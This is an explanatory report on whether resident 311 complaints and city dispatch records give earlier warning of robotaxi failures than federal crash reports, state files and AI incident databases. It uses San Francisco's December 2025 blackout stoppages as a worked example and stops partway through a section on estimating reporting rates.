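# Resident complaints and city service records as early warning for deployed autonomous systems

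## City complaint lines, driverless fleets and formal incident databases

In many North American cities, residents report potholes, missed trash pickups and late-night noise through 311, a phone line, app and web form for non-emergency problems. In cities with robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, some of these reports are about cars that stall in traffic, block a bus or honk through the night. Because such events seldom cause injury or damage, most never appear in the crash reports that fleet operators must send to regulators. The question is whether these minor complaints reveal a fleet's problems sooner than crash reports and other formal records of AI failures do.

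Official databases can differ in what they record about the same crash, as a case in San Francisco shows. According to a lawsuit she later filed, Jenifer Hanki was riding in the bike lane on 7th Street on February 16, 2025, when passengers in a Waymo robotaxi that had pulled over in a no-parking zone opened a rear door into her path. She alleges that she hit the door, was thrown into a second Waymo that had angled into the lane to park, and left in an ambulance with severe injuries. The press reported the crash only after she sued that June. In early 2026, The Frisc, a local news site, checked the records and found the crash in the federal database, but Waymo had not reported it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). San Francisco's database of injury collisions included the crash but didn't give the type of car or mention a second one, so a search for robotaxis would miss it.

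If the door had opened a few seconds later, there would be no crash record. The car would still have stopped where it should not have, and if the software routinely stopped cars beside bike lanes, others in the fleet would have kept doing it. A failure mode, meaning a repeatable way a system goes wrong, can produce many harmless events before a harmful one. The harmless ones leave a public trace only if a witness reports them.

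### What a city does with a complaint

Most 311 requests go to a city department that can fix the problem. When a resident reports a pothole, for example, the street department sends a crew to fill it and then closes the case. A city can't resolve a robotaxi complaint this way. In San Francisco, residents use the city's *Report autonomous vehicle feedback and incidents* form to give the time and place, who else was involved, the company or license plate, and any photos or video, and they receive a tracking number. Because California reserves the regulation of autonomous vehicles to the state, the city has no direct authority over the operator. It collects the reports and uses them in its talks with companies and state regulators. Texas law bars Austin from regulating the cars, and the city relays safety problems to operators and posts a weekly log of unvalidated reports, according to the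 City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page.

San Francisco also refers residents to the state DMV, the federal road safety agency, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service. One stalled car can therefore produce four reports, either one each to the city and these three agencies or four to the same place from different neighbors. Each message counts as one report, and all the messages about the same event, once a city merges them, count as one reported incident.

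Cities direct reports of some of the worst street failures to 911 instead of 311. San Francisco tells residents to call 911 if the incident is still in progress or needs an emergency response, and Austin tells them to call if the car is creating a dangerous situation. A 911 dispatcher sends police, firefighters or an ambulance and logs what they did, but may record the cause only in a line of free text. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked state regulators to reject Waymo's bid for commercial service across the city, citing a series of 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic or driving erratically. The stops lasted from minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The transportation authority thought the known incidents were probably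 a fraction of the true number, because most reports came from late-night hours, when few people are out to notice them, and because many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

Transit agencies and fire departments also record problems with driverless cars. When a bus driver stuck behind a robotaxi radios the control center, a dispatcher logs the bus line, the place and the delay. A fire crew obstructed by a driverless car can report it after the call. Staff make these entries as part of their job, so the records depend less on anyone's patience or mood than complaints do, and they describe consequences that matter to the city. But their coverage is limited, because transit logs omit streets without transit and fire crews file reports only about calls they respond to. Residents can report problems on quiet side streets and nuisances that don't delay buses or fire crews.

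### What a robotaxi does when it is unsure

A robotaxi uses cameras and other sensors to track its surroundings, and software does all the driving within set limits of area, road type and weather. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, meaning that no human needs to be ready to take over within those limits. When the software meets something it cannot handle, or a part fails, it should bring the car to what regulators call a minimal risk condition, which in practice usually means stopping. The California DMV has each company describe how its cars come to a controlled stop after a system failure, including how they move clear of the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". A stop that protects the passenger can therefore leave the car blocking a bus lane. A stoppage event is a robotaxi standing still in the road when it should be moving.

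When a driverless car gets stuck, a remote assistant can give its software information or a revised goal but does not steer, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. If neither gets the car moving, someone has to come and collect it. From the sidewalk, a car waiting for an assistant looks the same as one that has lost its data connection or one whose software can't handle a traffic cone, so a complaint recorded as "Waymo stuck at the corner" doesn't distinguish between them.

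A complaint about a robotaxi can carry more information than one about a human driver because a fleet generally runs the same software in every car, so a mistake one car makes may recur in any of them under the same conditions. During San Francisco's power outage of December 20, 2025, when traffic signals were dark, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo has since sent the fleet an update intended to handle dark signals better. An update can remove a failure mode from the whole fleet or introduce a new one, so older complaints may not reflect how the cars drive now.

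### The federal crash order

The main official record in the United States comes from a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, and expires three years after it was issued. It binds only listed manufacturers and operators (106 in 2026), and residents and cities cannot file reports under it.

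A listed company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. It has five calendar days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, led to a tow, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For less serious crashes, it has until the 15th of the following month. These must be reported only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or for any smaller amount if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. A company that learns of a scraped fender on July 1 can report it as late as August 15, 45 days later.

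Operators have to report an incident to NHTSA only if it is a crash, meaning a physical impact that results in actual or alleged damage, injury or death. A crash counts even if the robotaxi is not part of the impact, for example when its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other vehicles. But if a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for ten minutes and there is no impact, its operator does not have to report it.

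The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has "notice", which NHTSA defines as information from any source in any form, including customer complaints and press stories, whether or not the company has verified it. By that definition, a 311 report alleging a collision would start the reporting period once the city forwards it to the operator. Because complaints can lead to federal reports in this way, matching entries in the two records may not be independent.

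NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, but outsiders see less than the agency does. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its permitted operating limits, and parts of the written narrative. These details are much of what a reader would need to tell one failure mode from another.

In 2026 NHTSA declined requests from several commenters to widen its crash-reporting order. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects, but rejects mandatory reports of near misses because they would add to the companies' burden, and rejects collecting fleet mileage because the order is not meant for comparing companies. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency also believes that minor "fender benders" are less likely than more serious crashes to yield information it can act on. NHTSA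 has the most experience with the data, and its judgment counts against the idea that small failures are informative. However, that judgment concerns only small crashes. The order has never collected reports of stoppages without a crash, so NHTSA had no comparable set of them to assess. The agency does use consumer complaints and press reports when it decides whether to investigate.

Even in official records, most incidents are mild. The California State Assembly counted 927 reported crashes in the twelve months before June 2026. Of the 218 injury crashes since 2021, 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious injuries.

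### California's collision files

California has had its own crash reports for longer, but for years they did not cover most of what robotaxis did. The older rule, which remains in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, gave companies ten days to report any collision that caused injury or any amount of property damage. That was stricter than the federal threshold, but the rule applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. Companies no longer had to report collisions once a fleet moved to a deployment permit and began regular commercial service.

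The Frisc compared Waymo's DMV filings for 2024 and 2025 with other sources and found incidents missing as a result of that gap. The filings omitted a six-car pileup on January 19, 2025, that killed a man and his dog and damaged a Waymo. They also omitted Hanki's crash and the death of KitKat, a corner-store cat. Yet Waymo had reported a car that hit a raccoon on Highway 280 and another that ran over a vacuum cleaner. Waymo said that DMV reporting applies to testing and that most of its California driving is commercial deployment. The DMV would not tell The Frisc which permit applied when. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars were at fault in the missing crashes, and the omissions may well have been lawful. Even so, the filings are a poor yardstick because they can leave out deadly crashes.

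Before April 28, 2026, the California DMV's files did not cover stalls, in which a robotaxi cannot move under its own control. According to the California State Assembly, stalls had become common, and the DMV knew of them only through social media and news reports. The DMV was already relying on informal warnings but had no system for collecting them. *AV Reporting Requirements* (California DMV, 2026) summarizes the rules in effect since that date, under which collision reports follow the federal format and companies also report immobilized cars. Records from before and after the change are not directly comparable, and for the earlier years, a failure's absence from the DMV files is weak evidence that nothing happened.

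### Databases built from the news

Two public collections cover all kinds of AI failures, including those of robotaxis. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from anyone, which human editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

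The AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so its criteria are more open to small failures than the federal order's. But its coverage depends on what a few people happen to read, since most contributors pass on articles they come across. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for over 70% of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. No one has to meet a deadline, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that reports can take days, weeks or even months to appear in such databases.

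The OECD monitor uses a language model to label clusters of news articles about the same event. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns a week later may become a second incident. A cluster can also combine unrelated events. One entry from October 2025, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US*, combines San Francisco residents' complaints about all-night noise with a robotaxi in Atlanta that passed a stopped school bus. The cluster also contains articles on Waymo's plans for London and its service for business customers, and the model's label for the type of harm includes physical injury. Even entries without these errors can hide what went wrong, because they mostly contain high-level descriptions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that two crashes with different triggers and different errors can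 both be categorized as vehicle collisions.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel through which incidents reach a formal incident database. A robotaxi stalled in front of a night bus illustrates how each stage works.

1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable, and twenty passengers who get home late may not think of it as harm.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognize an AI failure, which an empty driver's seat makes fairly easy.
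3. Recording: a record has to come into being and survive, such as a 311 report, a line in the transit log or a phone video.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who will report it, in most cases a journalist.
5. Capture: a volunteer has to submit the article, or the news feed has to include it.
6. Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition, and a late bus might not.

Losses compound across the six stages, so if half the remaining events passed each one, only one in 64, or under 2%, would pass them all. The 50% rate is illustrative, since the framework has no measured pass rates. A complaint line has an advantage because it involves fewer stages. A 311 report still needs a witness who noticed, understood and cared, but it is complete at the third stage and doesn't need a reporter, an editor or a ruling on what counts as harm.

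Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to capture a fatal robotaxi collision under investigation easily but to miss slow, diffuse harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reached a similar view in *From Incidents to Insights*, which studied 962 AIID incidents: the press favors the surprising and the controversial, only a very small fraction of press reports reach the database, and almost all of those are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also describes a bias toward large companies in the English-speaking world. That bias should make robotaxi incidents more likely to be recorded, since Alphabet, Waymo's parent, has more linked incidents than any other listed company. A stalled Waymo is still left out because the event is so minor.

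Most of this is inferred from how the databases gather material, but Mengesha and colleagues offer one rough measurement for chatbots. They estimate that AI systems encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to the whole market and could be well off, but no reasonable correction would close a gap of that size. The entry counts are also a poor guide to the trend, since they grew sixfold while the estimated harm grew by two-thirds and the number of relevant conversations tripled.

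The most newsworthy incidents are also not always the most severe. KitKat's death made national headlines in a city where a cyclist's severe injuries went unreported for four months.

### Lead time, and what would count as early

Lead time is the interval between the first report of a failure mode and its first appearance in a formal database or regulatory action. Suppose a resident reports on March 3 that robotaxis are driving into a coned-off lane. On April 20, one of them hits a barrier there and does minor damage. The operator reports the crash on May 15, the last permitted day, and NHTSA publishes the report some weeks later. The complaint came 48 days before the crash and 73 days before the federal filing. The 25-day difference is reporting delay. Learning of the problem that much earlier helps researchers and journalists who would otherwise wait for the public file, but the crash could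 have been prevented only during the first 48 days.

Lead time compares complaints with public and regulatory records, not with the operator's own data, so it measures how much sooner people outside the company could learn of a problem. The operator will often know that a car has stopped before any resident calls, because California requires companies to monitor driverless cars continuously.

Lead time measured from the first report can overstate how much useful warning a city had. A large complaint log will contain a message about almost anything, so after a crash it is easy to find one that seems to have predicted it. An official reading the log before the crash doesn't know which message will matter. For that official, a warning begins with a signal, which is a pattern of reports that would be unlikely at the usual reporting rate and so merits investigation. The first signal usually comes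 later than the first report, so lead time measured from the first report is an upper limit on useful lead time.

How much there is to gain also depends on the failure. Applied to some typical events, the entry rules work out as follows.

| Event | City 311 log | Federal crash order | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi blocks a bus for ten minutes, touching nothing | If someone reports it | No, there was no impact | Only through a news story or a volunteer |
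| Robotaxis disturb a street every night | If someone reports it | No | Possible; the OECD monitor has such an entry |
| Another car taps a stationary robotaxi: $400 damage, no injury | Unlikely | No, the damage is too small and the robotaxi struck nothing | Unlikely |
| Robotaxi scrapes a parked car: $400 damage | If the car's owner reports it | Yes, by the 15th of the next month | Unlikely |
| Robotaxi strikes a cyclist | More likely a 911 call | Yes, within five days | Likely if the press covers it |

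The federal file never records the first two events, so it can't be used to measure lead time for them. The fair endpoint there is a regulator's action, such as an investigation or a recall. Other failures give residents nothing to report beforehand. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down over a small numerical rounding discrepancy. Complaints are most likely to give early warning of failures that are visible from the sidewalk and happen repeatedly before anyone gets hurt.

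Acting on early signals also means investigating false alarms. A city that treats every cluster of complaints as a warning will look into one household's feud with a charging depot, legal stops that looked wrong, and faults that a recent update already fixed. NHTSA estimates that a company spends two staff hours on a single crash report, and an inquiry into a vague pattern of complaints could easily take longer. If a city raised one signal a week and one in ten reflected a real fault, it would have about five real warnings and 47 false alarms a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the five faults would otherwise have caused, and on whether the operator keeps responding to the city after so many false alarms.

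## How many failures become a report

Five quantities determine how many incidents a complaint log can be expected to gain in a given period:

> reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the city logs it as an autonomous-vehicle matter

Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could occur, such as vehicle-hours in a district. Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of failures. Each of the other three terms is the probability that a step happens, given that the previous step happened. The product of these three is the capture rate, the share of failures that end up as reported incidents.

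Suppose a fleet operates for 1,000 vehicle-hours in a district in one week and its cars wrongly stop once every five hours on average, causing 200 stoppages. If someone notices half of them, one in ten of those leads to a report, and the city files 80% of the reports under the right heading, the log gains eight incidents, a capture rate of 4%.

If the log gains only four incidents the next week, the software may have improved, the operator may have sent out half as many cars, or a new dispatcher may have filed the reports under "traffic hazard". A city looking for early warning wants to know the failure rate, but the number of logged incidents also depends on the other four terms.

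### What raises or lowers each factor

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) shows that robotaxi trips in the city rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024. If complaints had grown tenfold over the same period, complaints per trip would have fallen by about 90%. Waymo stopped publishing local trip numbers in 2025, and no public source gives the miles each operator drives in the city. Test miles reported to the state DMV are a misleading substitute. They fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo shifted more driving to its deployment permit, which did not require mileage reports.

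The failure rate depends on road conditions and on how many other cars need help at the same time. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the answer. Assistants usually answer promptly, but when hundreds of cars ask at once, the requests queue and a routine check can turn into a stoppage. A larger fleet facing the same outage could therefore have more stoppages per car, unless the operator adds assistants to match.

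Whether anyone notices a stalled car depends on the hour, the street and above all how long the car stays there, because more people pass it over time. If each passerby had an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting the car, there would be at least one report 10% of the time with ten passersby and 63% of the time with a hundred. Real passersby are less independent, since some will assume that someone else has already called.

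The number of stalled cars matters too. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, says in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) that drivers will go around a single stalled Waymo, but a few stacked up look dangerous and prompt people to call 311. This is an expert's guess, but it fits the many calls that evening about intersections on a few busy streets. If Brooks is right, people will rarely report a failure mode while it affects one car at a time, which is when a warning would be most useful.

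A witness also needs a working phone. During the blackout, experts suspected that a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from their remote assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same loss would have kept some residents from reaching 311. One cause can thus raise the failure rate while lowering the chance of a report, in which case a calculation using ordinary averages for each factor will overestimate the number of reports.

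The last factor, logging, depends on city procedure. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, from records that the magazine Fast Company obtained, that San Francisco's transit dispatchers first flagged stalled robotaxis as "unplanned stops" and later got a category called "Driverless Car Incidents". A researcher who searched for only one label would see the count change suddenly when the dispatchers switched.

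The city has also changed which sources it counts. In 2023 its tally drew on 911 calls, staff reports, the press and social media (SFCTA, 2023). That August, officials told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the city had received almost 600 incident reports since driverless service began, but they could not say what fraction of all incidents this was. The companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, as Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) explained in *CPUC Status Conference*.

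### The blackout of December 20, 2025

Both figures needed for the calculation became public after a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. The CPUC asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped. Waymo normally treats such figures as confidential but disclosed them for this event.

According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Under the CPUC's definition, a stop counts as a stoppage event only if the car also can't proceed without outside help, such as an answer from a remote assistant. In over 96% of cases, the car then drove on by itself. In the remaining stops, about 64, someone retrieved the car by hand.

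The count given at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 was nearly the same, at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. The 829 vehicles stopped an average of 1.9 times each.

Even with these figures, the failure rate depends on the measure of exposure. If all 829 cars had been in the area for the full eleven hours, there would have been about one stop per 5.7 vehicle-hours, over a total of 9,119. Many were there for less time, so the true rate was higher. Waymo also said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day (*Waymo explains why robotaxis stalled during San Francisco blackout*, San Francisco Chronicle, 2025). By that measure, there were at most 23 stops per 100 crossings, and fewer if some stops happened away from dark signals.

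The city's side comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency that runs the streets and the Muni transit system filed with the police, fire and emergency management departments. The agencies counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, after merging repeated calls about the same event and excluding general complaints that named no specific location. They had counted six on the previous Saturday.

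The first 311 complaint came at about 2:30 p.m., when a caller reported an immobile robotaxi under a dark traffic signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. By Waymo's account, requests to its remote assistants did not clearly exceed the usual volume until about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., so an official watching the hourly count would have seen the peak only after Waymo had suspended service.

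The 42 reported incidents equal 2.6% of the 1,593 stoppages, or about one for every 38. The news-based databases have far fewer entries. The AI Incident Database covers the whole blackout in one entry, *Incident 1326*, with four linked reports.

A two-minute pause and a car that a crew has to fetch are very different events, however. If each of the 42 reported incidents concerned a different one of the roughly 64 retrieved cars, residents and city staff caught about 66% of the stops that mattered most and none of the others. The totals fit that reading as well as they fit an even 2.6% across all stops. Writing *a* for the capture rate of the 64 retrievals and *b* for that of the other 1,529 stops,

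> 42 = 64*a* + 1,529*b*

One equation cannot determine both reporting rates. If residents and staff reported 30% of the retrievals, for example, they would have reported about 1.5% of the rest.

Earlier experience suggests that long stops are more likely to be reported. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) found that in most early incidents involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since ceased operations, the car failed in a travel lane and a crew had to retrieve it. In the blackout, only 4% of Waymo's stops ended that way. The comparison is loose, because Cruise's early cars may have needed retrieval more often. Still, the reporting rate for long stops is probably well above 2.6%.

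### Why both rates are rough

The two counts cover different hours and areas. Waymo's runs from noon to 11 p.m., and the city's from 2 p.m. to midnight. Waymo counted only stops within the outage area, whose boundaries it did not publish. The city counted incidents anywhere in San Francisco and did not limit them to Waymo vehicles or to stoppages.

Some of the stops in Waymo's total may not have been failures. The company said the figure may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert's review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Waymo has an interest in making the number look less alarming, but its explanation is plausible because traffic was gridlocked that night. Excluding such stops would raise the capture rate.

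About a quarter of the city's incident records, ten or eleven, mentioned several autonomous vehicles. If one report covers five stalled cars, counting it as one captured stop understates how much the city learned. The table below shows how much the result depends on these assumptions, using one half and five cars as illustrative figures.

| Assumption | Calculation | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
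| Each incident matches one stop, and every stop was a failure | 42 ÷ 1,593 | 2.6% |
| Half of the logged stops were ordinary traffic | 42 ÷ 797 | 5.3% |
| Eleven of the incidents covered five cars each | 86 ÷ 1,593 | 5.4% |
| Both of the above | 86 ÷ 797 | 10.8% |
| Each incident concerned a different retrieved car | 42 ÷ 64 | 66% |

The low figure is fairly reliable, since even with both corrections people reported only about one stop in nine. The 66% is much less reliable, because it is a maximum only if each incident involved one car. If eleven of the 42 incidents had involved three cars each and the rest one, they would cover 64 cars, the same number that needed retrieval.

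The number of retrievals is also a poor measure of long obstructions. Waymo's retrievals include cars parked out of the flow of traffic, which few people would report, and exclude cars that drove away by themselves, some of which may have blocked a lane for half an hour. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those durations, no one outside the company can calculate the capture rate for the stops residents would care about.

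For the same reason, the rates can't safely be applied to other days. At 2.6%, the six incidents of the previous Saturday would imply about 230 stoppages, and at 66% they would imply nine long ones. Waymo has not published its count for that day. People may also have been more willing to report a stalled car when it was one of many, or less willing when the power was out and they had other problems.

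### Four channels and their overlap

San Francisco collected the 42 incidents through four channels:

| Channel | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Calls to 311 | 32 |
| Calls to 911 | 7 |
| Fire department leadership | 3 |
| Muni drivers | 3 |
| Total of the channel counts | 45 |

Residents calling 311 supplied about three-quarters of what the city knew. Even the 311 count depends on how one searches the log. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, writing three days after the blackout, counted 20 reports of Waymos impeding traffic between 4:30 p.m. and just after 10 p.m., a shorter period than SFMTA used.

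The channel counts add up to three more than 42, so at least one incident must have arrived through more than one channel. Overlap of this kind can help estimate how many events everyone missed, using a method called capture-recapture. To estimate the fish in a lake, a biologist marks one catch, releases it, and checks how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many more. With *n*₁ fish in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

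> *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The 311 list, with 32 incidents, can serve as the first catch, and the other three channels combined as the second. Ten of the 42 incidents never reached 311. If *m* incidents came through both 311 and another channel, the second catch contains 10 + *m* incidents, and the estimate is 32 × (10 + *m*) ÷ *m*.

The city did not publish which channels overlapped, so *m* could be anything from zero to three. The estimate is 139 events with three shared incidents, 192 with two and 352 with one. If all the overlap was among 911, the fire department and Muni, *m* is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. One more or one fewer shared incident can therefore nearly halve or double the estimate, and with numbers this small, chance could easily make that difference.

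All the finite estimates also fall far below the 1,593 stops Waymo logged. The method assumes that every event is equally likely to reach a given list and that the lists are independent. If both assumptions had held for all 1,593 stops, the expected overlap among the four channels would have been about 0.3 incidents, a tenth of what the city's totals imply.

The excess has two likely causes. A car blocking a bus at a busy intersection can prompt calls to several places, while a two-minute pause on a side street prompts none. Reports through one channel also lead to reports through another, since 911 dispatchers send out the fire crews whose leaders later report the obstruction. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if passengers on a blocked bus see the driver radio for help and decide not to call 311.

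Someone then has to recognize that two descriptions refer to the same event, which is difficult when several identical white cars have stalled within a few blocks. At best, the method would estimate the number of stops conspicuous enough to have a real chance of being reported. Even that estimate would require many more than three matches, and the city would have to publish which channels received reports of each incident.

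### Fewer records when staff are busiest

The blackout put heavy demands on the people who would normally document a stalled robotaxi. San Francisco's 911 center received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785. The fire department handled 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual. SFMTA told the CPUC that its transit interruptions were "very significantly undercounted" because employees put service ahead of manual reporting. It also said its controllers had described more incidents verbally than anyone wrote down.

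The surviving records have gaps. In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Drivers reported only three incidents in total, so reports of at least four of the seven must have come from someone else. City records show that first responders moved immobilized cars in at least four incidents, and each move took a responder away from other work. Waymo knew of only two such incidents, and SFMTA thinks even the city's count is probably far too low.

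Phone records fill in some of what the incident count leaves out. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had already failed them in June 2025. Only ten of the entries in the channel counts came from 911 calls or fire leadership. Staff called more than once about some cars, so the 31 calls do not represent 31 incidents. For example, they called twice about a disabled Waymo near Natoma and 7th Streets that had stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. But call times can be recovered afterward even if no one had time to write a report.

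Other warnings bypassed the four channels. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Residents posted many videos of stalled cars. Mission Local (2025) described the videos that evening, but SFMTA left them out of its count of 42.

When staff log a smaller share of failures during a surge, the surge looks smaller than it is. If failures rise twentyfold while the chance that staff log each one falls by half, their records increase only tenfold. The sevenfold rise from six incidents to 42 may hide a much larger rise in stoppages. How much this affects the total is uncertain, because most of the 42 came from residents, who do not have to fit reporting around emergency work and may have been quicker than usual to complain. The loss is clearest in the entries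 by fire crews and transit staff, which are the most likely to show that a stalled car delayed an ambulance or a bus. Such a delay is therefore less likely to be recorded during a disaster than on an ordinary day.

The conditions that stop many cars at once also tend to occupy city staff. Mission Local (2023) found in fire department reports that Cruise and Waymo cars appeared to struggle most in early 2023 when emergency services were already overstretched. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after fireworks in the Presidio (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). That November, Waymo paused service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A city that used staff entries to compare these events with an ordinary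 week would probably underestimate all of them.

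## Who reports and who does not

People in some neighborhoods report problems far more readily than people in others. Suppose two districts each have 200 stalled robotaxis, and residents report one in ten in the first district but one in fifty in the second. The city would receive 20 reports from the first and four from the second, and a map of the complaints would make the first look five times worse. Most of what researchers know about this distortion comes from 311 reports of older kinds of problems, such as potholes, damaged trees, floods and cold apartments.

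### Checking complaints against real conditions

One way to measure the distortion is to compare complaints with street inspections. In Kansas City, Missouri, inspectors had scored the pavement of 29,884 street segments from 0 to 100. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, divided the city into 500-meter squares and calculated how many street complaints each square should produce, given its pavement condition, street length and number of properties. They compared the results with the 47,952 complaints residents made from 2014 to 2017.

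Residents complained less than expected in 407 squares and more than expected in 583. Median income was $35,626 in the first group and $76,768 in the second. The under-reporting squares also had worse pavement, but this is partly a result of the method, since bad pavement raises the expected number of complaints. A separate survey is better evidence because it was not used in the calculation. Residents of the under-reporting squares rated street maintenance 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.91 elsewhere, so they had noticed the bad streets but still complained less than expected.

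In the under-reporting squares, most reports concerned public safety, especially the condition of buildings, while in the other squares over half concerned sidewalks, trash, trees and similar nuisances. If robotaxi complaints follow the same pattern, residents of poorer districts would report a car that nearly hits a child but not one that blocks a lane for ten minutes. The minor reports that might give the earliest warning would then be the most unevenly spread across districts.

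No one inspects every apartment for heat, so researchers studying New York's heating complaints have to estimate how many to expect. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.6 million heating and hot-water complaints. They found that households were less likely to call about a heating problem in neighborhoods with higher rents or more elderly residents, and more likely to call in neighborhoods with more Black residents. They suggest that some people may not call because they have other ways to get the heat fixed. Some of the New York patterns are the opposite of those in Kansas City, where the under-reporting squares were poorer and had more Black residents.

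Boxer and colleagues also separated buildings where nobody called from buildings where people called less than expected. A building with more households is more likely to produce at least one call, just as a stalled car is more likely to be reported when more people pass it. If each household had a 5% chance of calling, a building with four households would produce at least one call 19% of the time, and a building with forty would do so 87% of the time. For the same reason, a quiet street with few homes is less likely to produce a report, even if its residents are as willing to call as anyone else. In neighborhoods with many Spanish-speaking households that have limited English, each household was more likely to report a problem, but the buildings that did report made fewer calls than similar buildings elsewhere. Where the limited English speakers spoke Asian languages, both the likelihood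 of reporting and the number of calls were low.

The largest comparison of complaints with inspections, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), covers 9.6 million New York reports of 139 kinds and 1.04 million inspections of five kinds, from 2021 to 2023. It leaves out inspections that complaints had triggered, since those would carry the same bias as the complaints. Its models predict inspectors' ratings in each neighborhood. Predictions from complaints alone had a correlation of 0.10 with the real ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding past inspections raised the correlation to 0.53. Complaints were informative about rats but added almost nothing for the other four subjects, which included street and park conditions.

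Differences in reporting rates make it hard to rank neighborhoods by their complaints. They are less of a problem for early warning, which depends on noticing that something new has started. If people in a district always report 2% of stalls and reports there double, then stalls have doubled too.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Inspections are expensive, and no inspectors look for stalled robotaxis. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows how to estimate reporting rates from the complaint log alone, using repeat reports of the same problem. People in an area report quickly if a fallen branch draws a second and third report soon after the first, and slowly if it lies there for weeks without another report.

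The calculation has four steps.

1. Start the clock at the first report. Nobody knows when the branch fell, but by then it was certainly there.
2. Stop the clock when an inspector or a crew deals with the problem, or after a fixed maximum, which was 100 days in the main analysis.
3. Count the reports that arrived in between, without the first one. Every problem in the log has a first report by definition, so including it would inflate the rate.
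4. Add up these duplicates for all problems of the same type and divide by the total time on the clock.

The result is the reporting rate, usually written λ:

> λ = duplicate reports ÷ time observed after the first report

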